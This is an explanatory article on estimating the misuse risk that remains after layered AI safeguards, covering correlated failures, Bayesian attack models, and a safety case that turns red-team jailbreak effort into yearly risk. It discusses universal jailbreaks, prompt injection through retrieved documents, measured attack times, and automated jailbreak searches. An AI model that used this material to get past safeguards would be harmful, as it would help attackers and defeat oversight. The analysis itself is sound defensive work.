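# Residual risk of catastrophic AI misuse after layered safeguards

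## What is residual misuse risk, and who places safeguards where?

Residual misuse risk is the expected harm from malicious users of an AI model once every safeguard is in place. A safeguard, which much of the literature calls a "mitigation", is any protective measure, from filtered training data to checks on DNA orders. Safeguards come from the company that trains the model, the firms that build products on it, and organisations outside the AI industry, such as companies that synthesise DNA to order and public health agencies that watch for outbreaks. The safeguards that one attempt must get past form a safeguard stack. To estimate the residual risk, an analyst has to judge how often an attempt gets through the whole stack and how much damage follows when it does.

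In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. They define severe harm as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Catastrophic misuse is misuse that causes harm on that scale. These definitions set no minimum death toll, so people will draw the line in different places, but they exclude accidents and AI systems that act against their developers of their own accord. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines the two cases that matter most here, biological weapons and cyber offence.

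Risk means expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, adds that the sum must refer to a stated period and that it depends on more than the model itself. The same model can be low-risk if only vetted researchers can use it through a portal, and high-risk if anyone can download it for free.

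The term "residual risk" comes from safety engineering. As *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) explains, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses it for the risk that remains after treatment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety-critical industries also name a "risk owner", who either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. This arrangement is a little awkward for AI misuse because the developer makes the decision but other people would suffer most of the harm.

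Uplift is the increase in a malicious actor's chance of success that comes from having the model. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use uplift studies as a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines these as studies in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, for example, only an internet search. Running the study on the model without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) and again with them (post-mitigation) gives an idea of what those safeguards achieve. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of DNA-order screening, because screening comes later and applies to both groups equally.

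For a long time developers could avoid calculating residual risk. Shah and colleagues distinguish two arguments for releasing a model. In the first, the model is unable to help with severe harm, so its safeguards hardly matter. In the second, the model may well be able to help, and the developer relies on safeguards that testers have tried hard to break. The first argument has become harder to make. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). This is a weaker finding than that the models do help, but it has the same effect on the release decision. In 2026 developers rely on the second argument to release models they would consider too dangerous to release without safeguards.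 But Shah and colleagues concede that, while attempts to break safeguards show how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Residual risk and marginal risk

Residual risk is easy to confuse with marginal risk, which is the risk a particular model adds to a world that already contains other models and technologies. In a hypothetical example, a certain kind of attack would cause 100 expected deaths a year without AI models and 120 with the models already available. Releasing a new model would raise the figure to 200 without safeguards, or to 125 with all safeguards in place. The residual risk is then 125 expected deaths a year, and the marginal risk of the safeguarded release is 5 (125 minus 120).

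The baseline is disputed even in this small example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk in a world without language models, estimated from historical frequencies and case studies, and counts any risk above that as marginal. By that method, the marginal risk here is 25. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if the baseline includes existing AI systems, it is unclear whether a company should count its own earlier models or only those of its competitors.

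There is still a fair case for using marginal risk. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually prefers a limit on the increase in risk, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Marginal risk becomes a problem when the comparison is with other developers' badly protected models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. If ten releases each add 5 deaths to an initial total of 120, the total reaches 170, although no single developer has done anything that looks alarming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework allows marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a deployment. Marginal risk is useful for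 judging whether a release changed anything, but a low marginal risk does not show that the residual risk is tolerable.

### One attempt, from training data to public defences

The first obstacle to using a commercial AI model for help with a biological attack is training-data filtering. The upstream developer, meaning the organisation that trains the original model, can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is difficult because the datasets are enormous, filters make errors, and whether a text is harmful depends on context. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of this safeguard, treats it as one layer among several.

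If the model still has dangerous knowledge, its developer has normally trained it to refuse harmful requests. Attackers try to get past safeguards with specially designed inputs called jailbreaks. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not have to find a new one for each question.

The operator can run classifiers around the model. These are separate programs that score what the user types and what the model writes, and block what looks dangerous. They use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, perhaps from a vaccine researcher. These false refusals limit how strictly an operator can set the classifiers. Account checks work on a longer timescale. The operator can verify who users are, reserve the most capable model for vetted people, and look for patterns across many conversations, but it can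 close an account for misuse only after someone has noticed a problem.

People often use a model through an application built by another firm, without dealing with the developer. That firm is a downstream actor, a term for anyone who hosts, modifies, builds on or supplies services around a model after training. The firm can add its own filters, restrict what the product does and report incidents.

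An attacker needs more than advice from an AI model. Biological and chemical attacks also require materials, and the companies that sell them can screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, control reagents and check their customers. Cyberattacks don't require such purchases, but the attacker still has to get past the target's defenses, such as multi-factor authentication and prompt repair of known flaws.

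The last layer is public defences, which include outbreak detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine and vaccine stockpiles, or offline backups against cyberattacks. These mostly reduce the size of the harm, whereas earlier safeguards reduce its probability, so an estimate that counts only blocked attempts will miss much of their value. That value is hard to estimate, since Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats.

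*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards by whether they act on data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. The table instead sorts them by who has to act. Its last column covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

| Point in the attempt | Safeguard | Who is responsible | Does it still apply if the attacker runs a downloaded model? |
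|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Filtering of training data | Upstream developer | Yes, unless someone trains the missing knowledge back in |
| The model receives a request | Refusal training | Upstream developer | Only weakly, because further training can undo it |
| Request and answer pass through the service | Input and output classifiers | Whoever runs the model: the developer or a hosting company | No |
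| The user holds an account | Identity checks, vetting, monitoring, bans | Whoever runs the service | No |
| The user works through a product | The product's own filters, limits on use, incident reports | Application builder | No |
| The attacker seeks materials | DNA-order screening, reagent controls, customer checks | DNA synthesis companies and other suppliers | Yes |
| The attack is under way | Outbreak detection, quarantine, medical stockpiles | Governments and health agencies | Yes |

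Three of the seven safeguards no longer apply once a model has been downloaded, and refusal training then offers almost no protection. Much then depends on tamper resistance, which is how much further training an attacker needs to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. The developer also can't undo the release, because nobody can recall every copy of the model.

### The Swiss cheese picture and its gaps

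The usual illustration of layered safeguards comes from the study of accidents. In 1990, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, proposed that an organisation's defences resemble slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep changing in size and position. Some come from mistakes made on the day, others from weaknesses that lay dormant for months or years. An accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up and the hazard passes through. Aviation, medicine and the process industries adopted the model, and it became a common way to explain defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect protections.

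The *International AI Safety Report* brought the picture to AI policy. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues drew four slices: interventions during training, interventions at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society. The full report of February 2026 used the diagram again and compared the approach to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially.

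The picture of safeguards as layers with holes is a sound argument for having more than one, but it lacks nearly everything needed to estimate the remaining risk, including the size of the holes. The November update gives one measurement, which suggests a large hole: attackers who get ten attempts at a prompt injection (an input written to circumvent safeguards) succeed about half the time. But this figure relies on developers' own reports and covers only one type of attack, so it doesn't measure the chance of getting help with a pathogen.

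The diagram also doesn't show whether the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how much this matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing, and a single protection that fails 1% of the time would be better. Dung and Mai write about techniques for keeping AI systems well-behaved, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse. Estimating residual risk requires the joint failure rate, which is the share of attempts that every safeguard in the stack misses. This rate depends on failure correlation, which is 0 when two safeguards' misses are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. A high correlation may have a common cause, a single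 weakness or event that disables several safeguards at once. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as layers of "independent" safeguards, but someone still has to check that the safeguards are independent.

Misuse also differs from the accidents Reason studied because an adaptive attacker looks for holes in the safeguards, learns how they work, changes approach and tries again. Failure rates measured on a fixed set of test requests can therefore greatly underestimate how often the safeguards would fail against such an attacker.

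### One route and several

A route is one way to get the help an attack needs, such as through a particular company's model or a downloaded one. An attempt along a single route succeeds only if every safeguard on it fails. Adding a safeguard cannot make the attempt easier, as long as the other safeguards stay the same. If the safeguards fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply, so the chance that they all fail is very small.

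Multiple routes to a capable model favor the attacker, who needs only one of them. A company may build excellent layered safeguards around its own model while a competitor's are poor, or while an open-weight model of similar ability circulates without any classifiers. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the start of 2026. Theft could open another route, because someone who steals a closed model's parameters can run it without the operator's controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025. Improving the strongest safeguards may therefore reduce the world's residual risk only slightly, because the people they stop turn to other models. The size of the reduction depends on whether the alternative is capable enough for the attacker's purpose and whether the attacker has the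 skill to use it.

However, the routes later converge. Whichever model gave the advice, a person planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, and the same health agencies will be watching for the outbreak. A safeguard at one of these later points applies to every route that leads there, so an estimate of AI misuse risk should include even a DNA synthesis company that has never dealt with an AI developer.

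## How are the effects of several safeguards combined?

The simplest method is to multiply the safeguards' miss rates. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that it fails to stop. Dung and Mai used this method, called the product rule, for their ten protections. Under this rule, two safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss 1%. The rule is exact when the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

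Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the rule to an insurance company's AI assistant. When a user types a message meant to override the assistant's instructions, the model fails to refuse 40% of the time, an input classifier misses 30% and an output filter misses 50%. Multiplying these gives a combined miss rate of 6%. Miss rates for one type of attack are a poor guide to another, however. When the malicious instruction is in a document that the assistant looks up, the model alone lets 80% of attacks through. Adding the input classifier lowers this only to 76%, because the classifier doesn't have access to the document, and the output filter then lowers it to 42%.

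These percentages are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 2,000 requests per attack type and got results within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's. But the simulation also assumes that layers fail independently, so the agreement confirms the multiplication, not that real layers fail independently.

### Two safeguards with correlated failures

For two safeguards there is an exact formula that doesn't assume independence. Write p₁ and p₂ for the miss rates and r for the failure correlation. The joint failure rate, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, is then

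p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule. The second is how much more often both safeguards miss than they would by chance. This excess is the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation r times their two standard deviations. A miss is a yes-or-no event, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the miss rate. When both miss rates are 10%, the product of the standard deviations is 0.09, so the joint failure rate is 1% plus 9% times r. The table gives the results for this pair and for a pair of much better safeguards.

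| Failure correlation r | Joint failure rate if each misses 10% | Joint failure rate if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes the joint failure rate 3.7 times the product of the individual miss rates for the weaker pair, and about 31 times the product for the stronger pair. For a given positive correlation, multiplying miss rates understates the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are better. Developers with excellent safeguards are also the most tempted to multiply their miss rates and publish the very small result.

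A second safeguard still helps when its misses are positively correlated with the first's. At r = 0.3, it misses 10% of all attempts but 37% of the attempts that the first one let through (3.7% divided by 10%), so it stops the other 63%. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits, and that correlation shrinks this gain without removing it.

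Two safeguards together miss no more attempts than the better one misses alone, because any attempt that gets past both has also gotten past the better one. This upper bound holds however correlated their failures are, so it is useful when nobody has measured the correlation. If one safeguard misses 10% of attempts and another misses 1%, the pair misses at most 1%.

The same bound limits the correlation r. With miss rates of 10% and 1%, r can't exceed about 0.30, and at that value the weaker safeguard adds nothing. At the same correlation, combining two safeguards that each miss 10% still helps a great deal. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn that correlations can't be compared across pairs with different miss rates without normalising them first. The correlation can also be slightly negative if each safeguard is strong where the other is weak. At r = −0.11, two safeguards that each miss 10%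 never fail together.

The formula also requires the correlation to be measured on the same inputs for both safeguards. Testers might instead attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tuned against it, and compare which harmful topics got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that this measures something different. Both safeguards may be beatable on the same topic even if no single prompt beats both. Neither measurement predicts how well an attacker would do against the full stack, where safeguards run in sequence and one may change the text that the next receives.

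### Three or more safeguards

With three or more safeguards, individual failure rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all the safeguards fail together. Suppose that safeguards A, B and C each miss 10% of attempts and that every pair has a correlation of zero. The product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, because C could miss all, some or none of the 1% of attempts that get past both A and B.

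Analysts can account for dependence between safeguards by using conditional miss rates. They multiply A's miss rate by B's miss rate on the attempts that A missed, then by C's miss rate on the attempts that both missed. By the chain rule of probability, the product is the exact joint failure rate. If the three figures are 10%, 37% and 60%, the joint failure rate is 2.2%, which is 22 times the product of the headline miss rates. C may perform very well on general test requests and still miss 60% of the attempts that A and B missed, because those attempts have already got past two safeguards.

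In practice, each safeguard leaves fewer cases for testing the next. Out of 1,000 test attempts, A lets through 100 and B lets through 37 of those, so the estimate for C is based on only 37 cases. Testers can avoid the multiplication by attacking all the safeguards at once and counting what gets through, but measuring a very low failure rate still takes a very large number of attempts. This method also doesn't show which safeguard stopped the attempts that failed.

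### From requests to campaigns

Test results usually give a rate per request, but harm depends on the rate per campaign, where a campaign is everything one attacker does in pursuit of one attack. The two rates can differ greatly.

Suppose an attacker needs useful answers to ten different requests, and each request leaks half the time. If the leaks are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now suppose instead that half of all attackers find a universal jailbreak, which works on every request, and the rest get no useful answers. Each request still leaks half the time on average, but the chance of getting all ten answers is 50%, about 500 times higher. A test that measured only the leak rate per request would give the same result in both cases.

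Even when the leaks are independent, the 0.1% figure holds only if the attacker asks each question once. With three independent tries per question, the chance of getting an answer to a given question rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of getting all ten answers rises to 26%. With five tries, the chance of getting all ten is 73%.

For repeated tries, however, dependence lowers an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. If a single try succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the tries all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk when an attacker needs several separate pieces, and overestimates it when an attacker tries repeatedly for one piece. An analyst who assumes independence in both cases can't tell in advance whether the errors cancel. The number of tries is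 also uncertain, because each one takes time and may get the account closed, so a fuller estimate has to include how much effort an attacker will make.

The steps of a cyberattack can also depend on each other. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that an attacker who has found a way to move between computers on a network may be able to reuse it, which makes later moves more likely to succeed. They therefore ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic during the attack. This avoids multiplying probabilities that aren't independent, but the experts have to combine them in their heads, which Murray and colleagues list as a weakness of their method.

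### From failure rate to expected harm

A joint failure rate becomes a risk estimate only as part of a larger calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, uses the standard form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of completing every step × harm per success

The calculation covers one type of attack at a time. The harm that AI adds is the total harm across all types minus the harm that would have occurred without AI.

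Safeguards on the model mainly affect the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. In a hypothetical example, ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Each group has a 1% chance of success without an AI model and a 5% chance with a model's full help. The expected number of deaths a year is 100 if no group gets help and 500 if every group gets full help. The table shows what happens when the safeguards fail for only some groups, assuming that the number of attempts stays at ten and that the groups that get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the rest.

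| Share of campaigns that get past every safeguard | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 |
| 1% | 1.04% | 104 |
| 3.7% | 1.15% | 115 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 140 |
| 50% | 3% | 300 |

The first column must be a rate per campaign. Entering a rate per request instead could make the result wrong by a factor of hundreds, as the ten-question example shows. Safeguards on the model can't take the total below 100 in this example, because some groups succeed without the model. Reducing the total further requires measures that act on other parts of the formula, such as deterrence, which reduces attempts, or quarantine, which reduces the deaths from each success.

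*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats safeguards more coarsely, using a single multiplier for the conditions of release. The multiplier is 1 for a public API (a service through which customers' software can call the model), less than 1 if only vetted customers have access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, the calculated added cyber harm under public access is about $68 billion a year. Keeping it below $1 billion would require a multiplier of about 0.015, or 1.5%. If the multiplier were simply the share of attempts that get past two extra checks, and each check missed 10% of attempts, the multiplier would be 1% if the misses were independent. It would be 3.7%, which is above the target, if the misses had a correlation of 0.3.

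The dollar figures are weak evidence about actual harm. They scale with an estimate of global cybercrime damage of $500 billion (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), and the multipliers are the authors' guesses. The paper makes a strong claim only about public access, where the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion across that whole interval. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware. Expected harm combines many small losses with a few disasters, so a large total doesn't by itself mean that catastrophe is likely.

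### Steps that an attacker can do in several ways

The probability of completing every step is found by multiplying the chances of completing each one, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The joint failure rate of a stack of safeguards is calculated the same way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into six stages and makes AI's effect depend on which stages it helps with. If AI raises the chance of success at a planning stage from 50% to 100%, the overall probability only doubles, and it stays small as long as the laboratory stages remain very hard. This is a common argument for being less worried about AI and biological weapons.

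The argument is weaker if an attacker can complete one of the hard steps in several ways. If a plan has three steps with success chances of 50%, 10% and 40%, multiplying them gives the plan a 2% chance of success. Suppose the attacker can try three independent methods for the middle step, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the plan's chance of success rises to 5.4%. Counting only one method therefore understates the risk by more than half. Completely blocking one of the three methods would reduce the plan's chance of success only to 3.8%.

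*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that acquiring materials and delivering a weapon are both stages of this kind. However, the adjustment also assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. If the same lack of skill would defeat all three methods, having three is hardly better than having one, and the plan's chance of success is again close to 2%. If the methods never succeed in the same cases, the chance reaches 6%. The plain product is therefore a lower limit, and how far the true chance exceeds it depends on facts that nobody has measured. The paper does not settle whether real attackers have enough substitutes at these two stages, and suggests that the answer may differ between novices and expert teams.

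Testing a complete attack in a simulation avoids some of these assumptions, because the result already reflects any dependence between the steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With only ten runs each, these success rates are very uncertain, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.5's rate extends from about 3% to 56%. A simulated network may also be easier or harder to attack than a real target, and the paper finds no comparable test for biology.

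### How Bayesian networks represent dependence

Two companion papers from December 2025 are more systematic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the method, and Murray and colleagues use it to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events joined by arrows, where each event's probability depends on the events pointing to it.

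The diagrams combine events in three ways. An AND gate requires every step to succeed. An OR gate requires at least one of several methods to succeed, and the attacker may try them all. A CHOICE gate applies when the attacker can try only one of several methods, for instance because trying one would expose them before they could try another. In the three-method example above, an attacker who must commit to a single method has a 10% chance of succeeding at that step, which the OR formula would overstate as 27%.

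In the cyber models, the probability of each step depends on the previous step and on how well the attacker's AI system performs on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. A more capable system can make several steps easier at once, and the shared benchmark score lets the models reflect that. Of the earlier steps, the models take into account only the one immediately before. This simplification loses nothing if an attacker can reach each step only by completing all the earlier ones, but otherwise it can miss links between steps that are further apart.

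*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also allows for other shared causes, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers get past an AI model's safeguards 20% of the time, and those who do complete the rest of the attack 10% of the time. Unskilled attackers never manage either step. The average chance of success is then 10% for getting past the safeguards and 5% for the rest of the attack, which multiply to 0.5%. The correct figure is half of 20% times 10%, or 1%. Multiplying the averages gives half the true risk because it ignores that the attackers who can get past the safeguards are also the ones who can complete the rest of the attack. A network gives the correct figure if it has arrows from skill to both steps, which makes skill their common parent.

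The models account for uncertainty in experts' estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its plausible range and recalculates the total. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the total reflects that. Mixing experts' values within a draw would average out their disagreement and make the total look more certain than it is.

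The models still treat alternative paths to the same goal as independent unless they share a step that the model includes. They also don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that more people may try when success is more likely. If so, these two terms of the risk formula rise together, and multiplying their separate averages underestimates the total risk. The models treat each step as either a success or a failure, so they can't represent a success that leaves evidence behind and makes a later step harder. The gates also don't account for attack paths that nobody thought to include.

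A more detailed structure doesn't make up for limited data. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine scenarios, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight. For the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

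The largest gap for residual risk is that the cyber models include no safeguards on the AI. They assume that attackers have full access to its capabilities, which amounts to a joint failure rate of 100%. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that determined attackers can currently get around the safeguards of even the leading models. They propose that, as safeguards improve, modelers multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. But using a single average probability would repeat the mistake in the skill example, so each class of attacker would need its own probability.

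## How does red-team effort become a yearly risk figure?

The probability of obtaining unrestricted access, which Murray and colleagues would add to the risk formula, may be close to 100% for a patient attacker. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute's testers had examined. But the effort required varied greatly. An expert took 10 minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse and over 7 hours with another released six months later, though a pass-or-fail test would give both the same result.

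The alternative is to treat safeguards as a delay. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) introduces a safety case that AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT as an example of this approach. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular context. The example builds on AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), a five-step process in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and plan to keep checking after release.

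The safety case describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount to the yearly risk. Experts first have to agree that no other use of the assistant could exceed that limit. The developer also has to commit to keeping the safeguards in place. Most of the work goes into estimating how much the safeguards slow people down.

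### Measuring evasion cost

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would ask, covering every stage of the attacker's project in realistic proportions. Some of these requests are too dangerous to give to testers, so the developer may substitute safer ones, provided it trains the safeguards to block them as thoroughly as the originals. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the set, so it can't tune the safeguards to it.

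A red team of paid testers then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long each success takes. A grader compares each answer with what the unprotected model would have provided. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for success, while members of the public in a bounty programme earn money only when they succeed. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass. Testers may begin with the easiest requests, which a real attacker can't always do, so the measured times should underestimate how long a real attacker would need.

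In normal service, the developer fixes newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. Experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, but a tester with a working jailbreak could collect dozens before the next fix. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three successes or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

This test leaves out account bans. A separate team measures how long bans delay an attacker, and experts correct the result for illegal workarounds that testers can't use. The developer adds this delay to the time measured in the main test. The developer splits the tests because, as AISI notes, testing every safeguard at once is often difficult.

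The result is the evasion cost, E(r), the total time an attacker spends getting past safeguards to have r requests answered. The developer extrapolates this curve beyond what the testers measured, and needs to be more cautious if there are long gaps between tests.

Adding delays replaces the product rule, but it has a similar problem with dependence. Suppose that classifiers delay an attacker by 60 days and bans by 40. The total is 100 days if the attacker has to deal with them one after the other, but it may be only 60 if the attacker can work on both at once. It could also exceed 100, for example if every ban forces the attacker to start again on the classifiers. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, so a developer should not assume that the sum is a cautious estimate.

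### From evasion cost to expected harm

The safety case uses the effort needed to evade the safeguards as an input to an "uplift model". Threat experts supply the other inputs, drawing on tests of the AI model's capabilities where these exist.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | How attempts are distributed by the time people invest | Experts |
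| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without an AI assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Evasion cost for r requests | Safeguard tests |

The yearly risk without the assistant is again attempts times probability times harm, with the probability averaged over how long people persist:

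R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The risk with the post-mitigation assistant has the same form:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R_post − R_none, and this is the quantity that must stay below the developer's threshold. (The published equation for R_none prints p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. Taken literally, it would make the uplift zero or negative however weak the safeguards were.)

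The remaining unknown is p_post, the chance of success with safeguards in place. The model obtains it by shifting the pre-mitigation curve to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day to the unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes E(r) days longer, but the attacker then has the same chance of success as without them. Safeguards reduce risk in this model only because some attackers give up before completing the extra days.

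Protections outside the AI company fit into the same equations. Better outbreak response lowers D, and anything that makes it harder to buy materials or do the laboratory work lowers p_none and p_pre.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year. Half last 100 days and half last 300. Without AI, the chance of success is 0% after 100 days and 1% after 300. With the unprotected assistant, it is 1% after 100 days, 2% after 200 and 4% after 300. The safeguards take up 100 days of each attacker's time, however many requests the attacker makes.

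| | No AI | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, 100-day attempt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of success, 300-day attempt | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People who invest 100 days spend them all on the safeguards and get nothing. Those who invest 300 days have 200 left for the project, which gives them a 2% chance of success. Ten attempts at 2% make 0.2 expected successes a year. The unprotected assistant adds 0.4 successes to the 0.1 that would happen anyway, and the protected one adds 0.1, so the safeguards remove three quarters of the uplift. If each success killed 1,000 people, the residual risk would be 200 expected deaths a year, including 100 that would have occurred without AI.

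This result depends heavily on people giving up when they had planned to. If those in the 300-day group respond to the delay by working another 100 days, their chance of success returns to 4% and the expected number of successes rises to 0.4. The safeguards would then remove only a quarter of the uplift.

The same average delay can also leave different levels of risk. If half the attackers in each group find a jailbreak immediately and the other half lose 200 days, the average delay is still 100 days. But the first half have the same chances as with the unprotected assistant, while the other half have no better chances than without AI. Expected successes come to 0.3 a year, so the remaining uplift is 0.2, twice as high as when everyone loses 100 days.

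The risk also depends on whether safeguards delay attackers once or on every request. At three requests a day, 200 days of unprotected work corresponds to 600 requests. If each request takes an extra sixth of a day, those 600 requests take 300 days, and the patient group's chance of success is 2%, as before. The 100-day group does better than under the one-off delay, because it now completes about 67 days' worth of work instead of none. If the chance of success grows steadily over the first 100 days, the total rises from 0.2 to about 0.27 successes a year. The developer therefore needs the whole curve E(r), not just the time to the first successful jailbreak.

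The rule needs a floor for very long delays. Under the rule, a 250-day delay would leave the patient group with 50 days' worth of help and a chance of success below the 1% they would have without AI. They would do better to ignore the assistant, so p_post should never be set below p_none.

### How real attack times compare

The 100-day delay in the example is much longer than the attack times testers have reported. At eight working hours a day, 100 days is 800 hours, about 114 times the seven hours AISI's expert needed. An attacker who lost only seven hours from a 300-day project would keep almost the full 4% chance of success, so the safeguards would remove hardly any of the uplift.

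That comparison is too pessimistic for novices. AISI expects them to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, though it gives no figure. Its seven hours also cover only finding an attack that works, and an attacker may have to repeat that work after a patch or ban. Even when the model complies, its answers may be inaccurate or beyond a novice's ability to use. Still, a developer claiming a delay of months has to show what accounts for the rest of the time.

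Attack times also don't carry over from one system or subject to another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his AISI team took about 5 hours to unlock requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes to unlock other harmful requests to the same model. Between providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". Attack time was of the same order in 2026, when AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

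Tests in which nobody succeeds are harder to use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing window. The 1,000 hours are the participants' combined effort, so one attacker might need fewer. A skilled team may also be much faster than the average participant. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is reassuring but doesn't give a value for E(r).

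A developer that measures the effort needed to evade its safeguards in human time also has to consider whether attackers could buy computing power instead. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of AI chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That search would take about 80 years on one chip, but an attacker with 1,000 chips could run it in a month. In February 2026, AISI introduced its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks.

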